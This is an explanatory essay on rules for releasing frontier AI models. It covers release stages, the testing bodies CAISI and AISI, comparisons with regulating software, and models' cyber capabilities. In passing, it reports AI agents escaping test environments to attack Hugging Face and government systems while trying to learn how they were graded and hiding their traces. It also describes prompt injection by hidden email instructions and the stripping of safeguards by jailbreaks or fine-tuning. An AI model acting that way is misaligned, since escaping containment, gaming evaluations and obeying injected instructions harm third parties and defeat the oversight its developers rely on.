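# Safety Rules for Frontier AI: The Case for Standards, Review and Government Attention to Releases of Powerful Models

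## What is a frontier AI model, and what happens when one is released?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available ones are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The best models that anyone can download come from Chinese developers and trail these by some months. Frontier models affect coding, cybersecurity, drug discovery, defence, finance and employment. The companies that build them have mostly decided alone when to release them and to whom, and governments, researchers and the companies now disagree about whether that should continue.

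"General-purpose" means that one model does many unrelated jobs. A frontier model can draft a contract, repair a program and answer a chemistry question without being rebuilt for each task, whereas a chess program only plays chess. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), treats this as the main difference from conventional tools. It is also the main difficulty for anyone writing rules, since nobody can list all of a model's uses in advance.

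### How training works, and why testing has to follow it

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, plus a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. To train it, the developer starts with random weights and feeds in passages from an enormous collection of text and code. At each point in a passage, the program assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). A training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable, and repeats this trillions of times. In a later phase, the model attempts tasks, people or automatic checks score the attempts, and similar small adjustments make high-scoring behaviour more common. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes largely from this later phase.

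Engineers don't program a frontier model's individual abilities, such as doing chemistry. A developer can inspect every weight and still be unable to tell whether the model could find a flaw in a bank's software, so someone has to test it on that task. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager call this the unexpected capabilities problem in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They write that abilities have appeared or improved suddenly in new models, and that researchers have also drawn new abilities out of finished models by training them a little further, connecting them to tools or wording requests differently. A failed test therefore shows only that these testers did not draw out the ability with the tools they used.

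Tests can also overstate a model's ability, because the questions may have been in its training data. Scale AI and the US government's testing office therefore kept private the 600 questions in DualChem, a chemistry test they built together. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) gives the results for roughly 30 frontier models. The questions are "dual-use", meaning the same answer could help someone make a useful material or a harmful one. Models typically got about half of them right, and the best got about 67%. When a model recognised a question as possibly dual-use, it usually answered anyway. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but they did not find that pattern.

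### Two ways to define "frontier"

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model as frontier if its scores on a wide range of benchmarks (standardised tests) are no more than a year behind those of the best existing models. Anderljung and his co-authors instead define frontier models as highly capable models that could have abilities "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". Their examples include designing chemical weapons, exploiting holes in safety-critical software and evading human control.

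The two definitions will often give the same result for a new model, but their results can differ as the model ages. For example, the best model of its day might be able to help an amateur break into a hospital's network. Eighteen months later, when its successors are far ahead, it no longer meets the performance definition, but it still meets the danger definition unless the hospital has fixed its network. Conversely, if the best models of some year were all harmless, they would meet only the performance definition.

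Each choice has a cost for a regulator. The performance definition keeps the list short and points at the models that people understand least, simply because they are new, which is the reason Brundage and colleagues give for concentrating on them. But it drops old models that may be as dangerous as ever. The danger definition keeps them, and its list grows each year as cheaper models reach the same level of ability. It also requires somebody to test a model before anyone knows whether the rule applies to it. (Some laws avoid that problem by counting the computation that went into training.)

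In practice, people mostly use "frontier" in the performance sense and handle danger separately through capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which stronger safeguards or a review are required. This combination seems sensible, though it counts the best downloadable models as frontier models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put them less than a year behind the leading closed models, so they pass the one-year test. Brundage and colleagues nonetheless exclude these models from their auditing scheme because the safeguards and the problem of getting access are so different for them.

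### From the training run to open weights

"Release" means making a model available outside its developer, so it covers the last four rows of this table.

| Stage | Who can use the model | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The team running the training and testing early versions | Yes, by stopping the run or deleting the file |
| Internal use | The developer's staff, and AI agents working for them | Yes |
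| Selected partners | Named organisations, under agreed terms | Yes, by closing their access |
| Paid access through an interface | Customers, and the users of whatever they build | Yes, though the customers' products may stop working |
| Public product | Anyone with an account | Yes, for one user or for all |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable computers | No |

Internal use is easy to overlook because nothing has visibly happened yet, but it matters more than it used to. In a transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the British prime minister read from a letter that the UK's AI Security Institute had sent on 29 November. The letter stated that AI companies "are now using AI to build their next models". A model can therefore do consequential work, and cause damage, long before any outsider sees it. The Commons committee refers to recent incidents in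 which AI agents, models that carry out actions on computers by themselves, broke out of test environments and accessed government systems. A rule that takes effect only at release does not cover what a model does before then.

Only a few selected partners get this kind of access, but their model may be more permissive than the public's. Brundage and colleagues note that developers give some customers versions with fewer guardrails. A company testing its own defences, for instance, may need a model that will write an attack.

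Paid access usually runs through an application programming interface, or API. The customer's software sends requests to servers that run the model for the developer and return its answers, while the weights stay on those servers. A public product such as a chatbot works the same way, but with a user interface and far more users. Since every request passes through those servers, the developer can filter requests, look for patterns of misuse and close accounts. These safeguards sometimes fail. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, skilled attackers given ten attempts got past them about half of the time. The developer can still detect such failures and fix them. Withdrawing access prevents future use, but it does not remove instructions that somebody has already saved.

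With open weights, the developer publishes the file itself, so anyone can run it privately, study it or adapt it. These are real benefits, and Anderljung and colleagues call open release of models below the frontier an important public good. But *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes two properties that distinguish this stage from the others. Nobody can recall the file, and users can bypass its built-in safeguards, either with carefully worded requests ("jailbreaking") or with a short extra round of training ("fine-tuning"). If refusing is a pattern in the weights, anyone who has the weights can change it through training. The Chinese company Z.ai published its model GLM-5.2 in this form on 16 June 2026. The US government's testing office assessed the model, but could not have recalled the copies whatever it found.

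Models can skip stages or go through them in a different order, and some never leave internal use. Theft can also move a model to a later stage in the table. Training a frontier model costs a great deal and running one costs much less, so a thief who copies the weights gets most of the value, and no one controls how the thief uses them.

### One invented model, five kinds of check

Policy proposals often use the words standard, evaluation, review, audit and licence together, but each commits a government to something very different. Suppose a developer called Halden has trained a model called Wren and wants to sell access to it.

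A standards body published a document that requires developers to measure how much a model helps people without chemistry training plan the production of a listed toxic agent. If the help exceeds 10 points on a stated scale, the model must refuse at least 99 out of 100 such requests, including requests from people skilled at tricking it. This is a **safety standard**, a written requirement that someone can check. Halden can ignore it unless a law, a contract or an important customer requires it to comply.

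Halden now runs an **evaluation**. Forty volunteers write plans, half using only the internet and half using the internet and Wren. Experts mark the plans out of 100, and the averages are 12 and 31. The 19-point difference is the "uplift", the help Wren gives beyond what these people could manage with the internet alone. Whether 19 points is too much depends on the standard, not the evaluation. Under this standard it is, so Wren has to meet the refusal requirement. DualChem also produces only measurements, a score and a refusal rate, and Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that judging the results and deciding policy was the government's job. The method for evaluating uplift is also unsettled. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a draft guide to it, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

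The next step is a **pre-release review**, in which Halden gives a government team three weeks with Wren. The team repeats the test, then finds that requests disguised as exam questions get past the refusals 8 times in 100. Halden retrains Wren and the team tries again. The review consists of many evaluations, and its main purpose is to have someone other than the developer judge them. The law or agreement behind the review determines whether Halden has to wait for the team to finish or take its findings into account.

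An **external audit** is about Halden more than about Wren. Auditors from an independent organisation read internal records and interview staff. They discover that the volunteers used a version of Wren six weeks older than the one for sale, and that 400 employees could copy the weights. No amount of testing Wren would have revealed either fact. Brundage and colleagues define an audit of this kind as verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. They also warn that the conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems. (These authors use "evaluation" broadly, for measuring organisations as well as models. The narrower sense, a test of a model, is the more useful one for keeping the five apart.)

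Finally, suppose the law forbids the release of a model like Wren without official approval. This is called **licensing**. Halden submits its test results, the review team's findings and the audit, then waits for an official to approve or refuse the release. The biggest change from a voluntary review is that Halden can no longer go ahead if the government does not answer. Someone can consistently support standards, reviews and audits but oppose licensing. Anderljung and colleagues, who favour regulation, thought that a suitable regime might include licences but left open whether they were warranted or feasible yet.

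### CAISI and AISI

Two government bodies do much of the outside testing of frontier models. The American one began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's NIST. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name most writing about it uses. In October 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the federal government replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the change more aspirational than accurate.

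CAISI cannot compel a developer to hand over a model. Under the mandate described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and helps industry write voluntary standards. It must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, so it is both a tester and an advocate. By June 2026 it had new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The office is small, with $10 million a year, and in November it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center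 for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Two former officials said the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally.

The British body, AISI, also dates from November 2023. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 (AI Security Institute, *Fourth progress report*). It is the much larger of the two, listing £66 million in yearly funding, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed problems found by AISI and CAISI before releasing their models. Yet AISI is not a regulator either, and it depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests. That may change, because in October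 2026 the British government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the amendment would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever in the world they are.

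## How does releasing a frontier model differ from releasing consumer software?

Neither CAISI nor AISI can block a release, so a frontier model mostly reaches the public the way a phone app does, when its developer decides it is ready. Much of the case for rules rests on the claim that frontier models are too different from apps for this to be sensible. Some of the claimed differences are real, but others are old problems with software, and software is subject to more rules than people making the comparison usually assume.

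### How an ordinary app gets released

A small company can release a budgeting app without government approval. Apple and Google check it against their own app store rules, but a laptop program can skip the stores altogether. Users accept a licence, usually without reading it, that typically supplies the app "as is", without warranties, and caps the company's liability at the price paid or another small sum. The company might send the app to 1% of users first, watch the crash reports, and widen the release if nothing breaks. If someone finds a fault in March, the company can release a repaired version in April.

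This is a reasonable way to release a budgeting app. Real users find faults that no test team would, and a repair costs almost nothing to distribute. The harm from a typical fault is small, and it falls on someone who chose to install the app and can delete it. Releasing a frontier model this way is reasonable only if the same conditions hold.

### The law that already applies to software

In the United States, state contract law lets a seller disclaim most implied warranties if the disclaimer is conspicuous, and courts have generally enforced software licences since the 1990s. But under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted and courts often apply to packaged software, a clause limiting damages for personal injury from consumer goods is presumed unconscionable. A licence also binds only the people who agreed to it, though negligence law generally doesn't compensate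 outsiders who lose only money because of a bug.

Once software is released, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, whatever the licence says. In 2020 it accused the video-call company Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption that it did not provide, and Zoom settled by agreeing to set up a security programme. Product liability law, which also applies after release, makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective goods, but courts have been slower to apply it to software. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI.

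Software whose failure could kill someone often needs approval before release. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many programs that diagnose or treat disease, and in 2018 Apple needed its authorisation to offer an electrocardiogram app on a consumer watch. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft together with their software. It accepts a standard for this called DO-178C, under which engineers grade each piece of software by the worst thing its failure could cause. For the most critical grade, they must trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it and the code back to the requirements, and show that their tests have exercised each decision in the code.

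The European Union now regulates ordinary software as well. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The main obligations apply from 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to design products securely and fix vulnerabilities for a support period of normally at least five years. Most manufacturers may assess their own products, but makers of browsers, password managers and operating systems need an outside assessor unless they follow recognised standards.

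The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. No licence can exclude this liability, and the injured person need not have bought or used the product. (Both EU laws largely exempt free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.)

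So software is regulated, but whether it needs approval before release generally depends on its intended use. The FDA does not regulate a statistics package until someone sells it for diagnosing patients. The Cyber Resilience Act is broader, but it mainly covers the risk that attackers will break into a product, and much less the risk that the product's owner will use it to break into someone else's.

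### Three problems with treating a model the same way

Anderljung and colleagues argue that rules for particular uses will miss some of the worst dangers from frontier models. They describe three problems that they say make regulating these models "fundamentally different from the regulation of other software".

Testing can miss some of a model's abilities (the unexpected capabilities problem), and users keep finding surprises after release. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. If nobody knows which dangerous abilities a model has, a regulator cannot list the people who will use them, and the likely culprits are criminals or hostile governments, who are harder to supervise than hospitals and airlines. The paper acknowledges a dispute over whether abilities appear suddenly. Some researchers think the jumps come partly from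 tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers. But an ability that grew smoothly while nobody was measuring it would surprise a regulator just as much.

The deployment safety problem is that developers struggle to make safeguards reliable. For example, an attacker can email hidden instructions to someone whose AI assistant reads their inbox, and the assistant may follow them and pass on private data. A harder problem is that the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on facts the developer never sees. A company's communications team and a propagandist can both use persuasive copy, and a safeguard strict enough to stop the propagandist will also hinder the company.

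Frontier models can also spread through deliberate publication, theft, leaks and imitation. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its model LLaMA, and within about a week people had posted them on several websites. In March a Stanford team spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to behave like ChatGPT, using answers from an OpenAI model. By contrast, outside researchers took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. The paper warns that its examples may not be typical.

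These problems make one another worse. No safeguard specifically covers an ability that nobody has noticed, and by the time someone notices it, copies of the model may have spread widely. This was partly a forecast in 2023. The authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, wrote then that existing models did not yet seem to have such severe capabilities.

Advocates of rules can add two more differences. A model can harm people who never used it, and developers cannot recall some releases. The first has already happened. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when they escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The immediate damage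 was limited.

### A browser, an encryption program and a hacking tool

A frontier model differs from ordinary software in kind if it has a property that ordinary software lacks, and in degree if ordinary software has the same property to a smaller extent. Comparing a frontier model with a budgeting app makes a difference in kind too easy to find. Better comparisons are a web browser, an encryption program and a penetration-testing tool, which security staff use to attack their own systems and find weak points.

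Releasing consumer software can also be irreversible, so irreversibility does not set frontier models apart. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that let anyone encrypt email, and copies soon spread abroad. The US government investigated him for about three years over a possible breach of arms-export law, then dropped the case. Prosecuting him would not have recovered the copies. Open model weights cannot be recalled either once people have downloaded them. A model that runs only on its developer's servers is easier to withdraw than a browser, because the browser is already on people's computers.

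Patching works better for browsers than for open-weight models because browser users want the repair as much as the company does. Someone using an open-weight model to attack hospitals has no reason to install a version that refuses to help. But the same was true of the encryption program PGP, since a criminal was unlikely to switch to a version that let the police read the messages.

Proliferation is also a familiar problem in software. The company that sells Cobalt Strike, a penetration-testing tool, vets its customers, yet ransomware gangs used cracked copies for years. In June 2024 a police operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency took offline 593 internet addresses that hosted illicit copies. Frontier models are easier to control in one respect. Training one takes so much computation that, for a while, only a few companies will have models worth controlling, whereas one person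 could write PGP.

Ordinary software can also harm people who don't use it, so this difference is again one of degree. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations, and most of the people affected had never used CrowdStrike's product. A frontier model could do more harm, and much more if it could help somebody make a pathogen, which is a good reason for stricter rules. Existing law also leaves gaps for outsiders. The new EU directive compensates only natural persons, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not claim under it.

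Unreliable safeguards distinguish frontier models from consumer software less clearly. Programmers who repair a memory fault in a browser can point to the faulty lines and often demonstrate that the fault is gone. Training a model to refuse a disguised request makes similar requests succeed less often, but nobody can prove that the model will refuse the next one. Spam filters have worked this way for decades. They catch most spam, attackers adapt, and developers retrain the filters. The practical difference is that a frontier model's occasional failures can do more damage.

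A frontier model can have abilities that its own developer did not foresee and has to discover by experiment. The most awkward comparison for this distinction is the fuzzer, which the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan raise in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Fuzzers are programs that feed another program huge numbers of odd inputs until it misbehaves. For years they have found vulnerabilities on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Nobody knows in advance which vulnerabilities a fuzzer will find, but its author knows that it finds faults in software and will never turn out to have an unrelated ability, such as skill in chemistry. Browsers let people do things that the browsers' makers never imagined, but only because other people build the websites, whereas a frontier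 model's unforeseen abilities are part of the product itself.

A frontier model can also do things its developer never instructed it to do. In 1988 the Morris worm, a student's self-copying program, spread much further than the student intended and disabled thousands of computers, but it was still following the instructions he had written for spreading. By contrast, attacking Hugging Face was not part of OpenAI's test.

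This looks like a difference of kind, and it is the only clear one of the five. "Fundamentally different" therefore fits one of the three problems in the 2023 paper much better than the other two, which matter mainly because they make it more harmful to discover an ability late. The most direct implication is that someone should look for dangerous abilities before release. The comparison with software doesn't settle whether an official should then be able to forbid the release.

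### Aircraft as the better model

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, recalls that AI seemed mundane to people who looked only at what it could do at the time, "similar perhaps to the latest consumer app or cryptocurrency". Most policymakers and companies saw no reason for anything but a hands-off approach. Amodei concedes that they had a point, since nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic concluded that detailed laws would probably produce pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. It instead supported transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results.

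Amodei changed his position mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at exploiting software flaws showed, he thinks, that AI models had become tools of national strategic importance. He now compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill large numbers of people if badly designed or operated. Using the FAA as his example, he proposes that frontier models be required to undergo technical testing and auditing, and that the government block or reverse the release of any that fail to meet high safety standards.

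The analogy with aircraft certification explains well why a check is needed, since neither passengers nor the people living under the flight path can inspect an aircraft. It is a weaker guide to how the check should work. Aircraft certification starts from requirements that engineers wrote down, and DO-178C depends on connecting each piece of critical code to one of them. No one wrote a requirement for a frontier model's knowledge of chemistry, and no particular lines of code contain it. Also, a release can be reversed only if the model is kept on the developer's servers.

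Drugs are a closer match, because the FDA can approve a drug without fully understanding how it works, as long as trials show that it works. But Amodei himself complains in his essay that drug candidates typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and he asks for a faster process because he fears that AI-designed medicines will overwhelm it. Frontier models have successors within months, so their regulator would have to work far faster than drug agencies do, and the comparison with aviation does little to show how.

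Amodei's company would have to obey these rules, but it could afford to comply more easily than a small competitor could, so readers have reason both to credit the proposal and to be wary of it. Amodei later went further and called for the industry to "pace the frontier". The business newsletter Stratechery dismissed this as unrealistic and "mostly geared to political control of AI".

### AI as "normal technology"

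Narayanan and Kapoor had set out the main alternative a year earlier in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that its economic effects will take decades because organisations change slowly. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the label is compatible with enormous effects. Five months later, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) responded to misreadings and explained that "normal" means neither mundane nor predictable.

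Narayanan and Kapoor start from nearly the same premise as Anderljung and colleagues but reach the opposite conclusion on policy. Both groups think a developer cannot foresee all the ways people will use a general-purpose model. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that regulators must deal with the model itself, since they cannot find all the dangerous users. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that if the risks are so hard to determine before release, decisions made before release will be poor. They would rather put defences where the harm would occur.

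Resilience is a society's capacity to absorb a shock and limit the damage. Defences against biological weapons include screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Defences against cyberattacks include paying people who report vulnerabilities and helping schools, hospitals and power grids test their own systems. These defences work whether or not the attacker used AI. The alternative is nonproliferation, which restricts who can get powerful models, for instance through licences or bans on open weights. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that nonproliferation is close to unenforceable because the knowledge is widespread and costs keep falling. It also argues that nonproliferation creates single points of failure. If everyone relies on a few models, one flaw can affect them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

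They also object on grounds of liberty. They write that a state should not restrict people on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they think predictions of AI catastrophe are such beliefs. This objection is stronger against a rule based on a forecast than against one based on a test result. If a regulator can watch a model break into a copy of a hospital's network, the model's ability to do so is no longer a matter of belief, though people can still disagree about how many attackers would use it.

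The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument but not their conclusion about safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) argues that AI is abnormal because its dangerous abilities can emerge without the developers' knowledge (the unexpected capabilities problem), and that this could justify extraordinary regulation, including stopping companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an intervention becomes more extraordinary if it acts on anticipated harm, if it burdens companies rather than the people who misuse their products, and if it bypasses the normal democratic process. They cite the US restrictions on encryption, which courts and presidents eventually rolled back, and note that encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

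Kapoor and Narayanan's use of fuzzers as a precedent is less convincing. After a fuzzer finds a fault, a skilled person usually still has to turn it into an attack and carry it out, whereas an AI agent can do more of that work itself. They also admit that earlier transitions were rough, with a period when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and that limiting access to the most advanced models might help in the short run. Resilience also requires the US government to pass laws, fund defences and coordinate its agencies, and they acknowledge that it has so far done little of this. They estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by a few months, and a hospital that takes months to install updates cannot become resilient in that time.

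The events of summer 2026 led Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) to acknowledge, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. They now want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how these companies govern themselves. They still think the AI-as-normal-technology framework holds up. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to find out how OpenAI was grading them, and they were bad at hiding their traces, so the public learned of the problem while such agents were still far from causing serious harm. In a talk that summer, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026)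 had already said that the framework might fail if there were a sharp break in progress, for example if AI systems began to improve themselves.

The two sides are closer than their labels suggest. A legal scholar who reviewed the original essay in Jotwell reads it as opposing only overly aggressive safety laws, such as the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and not laws against the present harms of AI. Kapoor and Narayanan favour transparency and auditing, and they regard voluntary testing before release as a mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare. They disagree with Amodei over the power to forbid a release, and over how long that power would stay useful once similar models were available elsewhere.

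Rejecting the word "normal" doesn't settle that disagreement. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, calls the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong", but accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may still be correct. If adversaries have a dangerous technology, it argues, that is a reason not to slow down the people building defences.

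## What can frontier models do in coding and cybersecurity?

Cybersecurity is a good test of the argument that rules should not slow down the people building defences, because attackers and defenders both want models to find flaws in software. In 2026 frontier models became so good at this that Anthropic withheld one from the public, and models that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing broke into other organisations' computers.

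### Why coding skill is also hacking skill

A vulnerability is a software fault that lets someone do something the software's owner did not mean to allow. Suppose a library's booking program lets members cancel reservations. It checks that the person is logged in, but not that the reservation is theirs. To notice this, a model has to work out what the code will do for different users and compare that with what the library intended. It needs the same skill to write the program correctly. Once it finds the fault, it can fix it by adding the missing check or exploit it by cancelling a stranger's reservation.

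This makes it hard to train a model that helps with repairs but refuses to help with attacks. People who maintain software want proof that a reported fault is real, and the best proof is often a working demonstration, which is also the start of an attack. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic worried most about what its model Claude Mythos Preview could do after finding a fault. The model could turn faults into working attacks and combine several into a complete attack. This ability also helps defenders, since a team with 500 reported faults can start with the ones an attacker could use.

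Large rewrites of existing programs suggest how well models now code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Jarred Sumner, the creator of the programming tool Bun, reports that Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, according to Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). The engineer who drove most of that work put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

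A rewrite is easier than a new program because the old version shows what the new one should do. But these projects matter for security, because Rust's compiler rejects most code with the memory faults that cause many serious vulnerabilities. A cheap rewrite in Rust can therefore remove a whole class of vulnerabilities.

### From discovery to an installed repair

A vulnerability is dangerous from the day an attacker can exploit it until users install a patch. A capable model affects every stage leading to that patch.

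| Stage | What happens | Help for defenders | Help for attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Someone notices the fault | They can find old faults before anyone abuses them | They can find the same faults and tell nobody |
| Reported | The finder tells the maintainers | The model can check the fault and draft the report | A flood of weak reports can delay the serious ones |
| Patched | Maintainers write and test a repair | The model can draft the repair | The published repair hints at where the fault was |
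| Installed | Users update their software | The model can help test the update | They can still attack everyone who has not updated |

By convention, someone who finds a vulnerability waits 90 days before publishing it, or until about 45 days after a patch if one comes first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the wait gives users time to update.

Suppose defenders need 5 days to find a fault, 5 to report it, 14 to patch it and 56 to get most users to install the patch, for a total of 80 days. An attacker with the same model needs 10 days to find the fault and build an attack. These figures are hypothetical except for the 14 days, which is Anthropic's average for serious faults found by Mythos Preview. If both sides get the model on the same day, users are exposed for 70 days. If defenders get it 60 days earlier, the exposure falls to 10 days. Doubling the model's speed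 at finding faults would barely change either result, because defenders spend most of their time on later stages that attackers can skip.

Defenders have a lasting advantage. A patch protects everyone who installs it against every attacker, and developers can check new code before anyone uses it. After a dangerous period in which defenders catch up, widespread capable models could therefore make software much safer.

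### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to give defenders such a head start. On 7 April 2026 it announced that it would limit Mythos Preview to a chosen group of technology and cybersecurity companies until safeguards could control the model's most dangerous abilities. OpenAI was preparing a similarly limited release, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

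Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, started with about 50 partners, many of which maintain software that the internet depends on. Within about a month, they had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the two most serious grades. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 faults, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its browser Firefox, over ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

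Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. The model reported 23,019 vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People, mostly at six independent security firms, then checked 1,752 of the vulnerabilities rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 of these, about nine in ten, were real. They agreed with the severity rating for 1,094 of the real ones and found that the model had rated the rest, nearly a third, too highly.

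Repairs came much more slowly. By 22 May Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 high or critical vulnerabilities, and they had patched 75. Across all severities, they had patched 97 of 1,596, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Many reports were recent, and Anthropic thinks it missed some patches. But several maintainers were short of time, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies repaired their own code faster, using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

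In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move". He disputes that Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities better than other models, finds it odd that so few have been patched, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust without releasing details. The last objection is partly unfair, since publishing an unpatched vulnerability would help attackers. Still, outsiders cannot check the figure of 10,000, which comes from Anthropic, the company selling the model, and its partners. The open-source figures deserve more weight because other firms did much of the checking.

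### What outside testers found

Britain's AISI provides better evidence on whether Mythos Preview was a real advance. It tested the model on "capture-the-flag" challenges, which require breaking into a practice system and retrieving hidden data. It also used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attack succeeds only if the model completes many steps in order. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on the challenges and significant improvement on the simulated attacks.

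About a month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Ten attempts is a small sample, so the true success rate on the second range could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker may need to succeed only once. At a 30% success rate, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success, provided nobody notices the failures and shuts the attacker out.

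Real defenders would often notice. In April, AISI had found that Mythos Preview could not reliably attack hardened networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. Anthropic's own tests measured a narrower skill. On CyberGym, a benchmark built from vulnerabilities in real software, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. That is a solid gain, but it does not rule out Schneier's view, since the older model could already do most of the test.

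These results are more than six months old, and newer models have overtaken the ones AISI tested in the spring. The July attack on Hugging Face showed that models could get deep into a real company's systems, although it took hundreds of agents and an enormous amount of computation. In August, OpenAI wrote that its Astra-class models might have "cyber-critical capabilities".

### Weaknesses in cryptography

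Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords private. Replacing a weak cryptographic method can take years because many products have to change together. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two weaknesses that researchers found in July using Mythos Preview. One affected HAWK, a digital signature method that NIST was considering as protection against future quantum computers. It halved HAWK's effective key strength, so users would need keys twice as long for the same security, as CyberScoop explained. The other affected a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither weakness put any system in use at risk.

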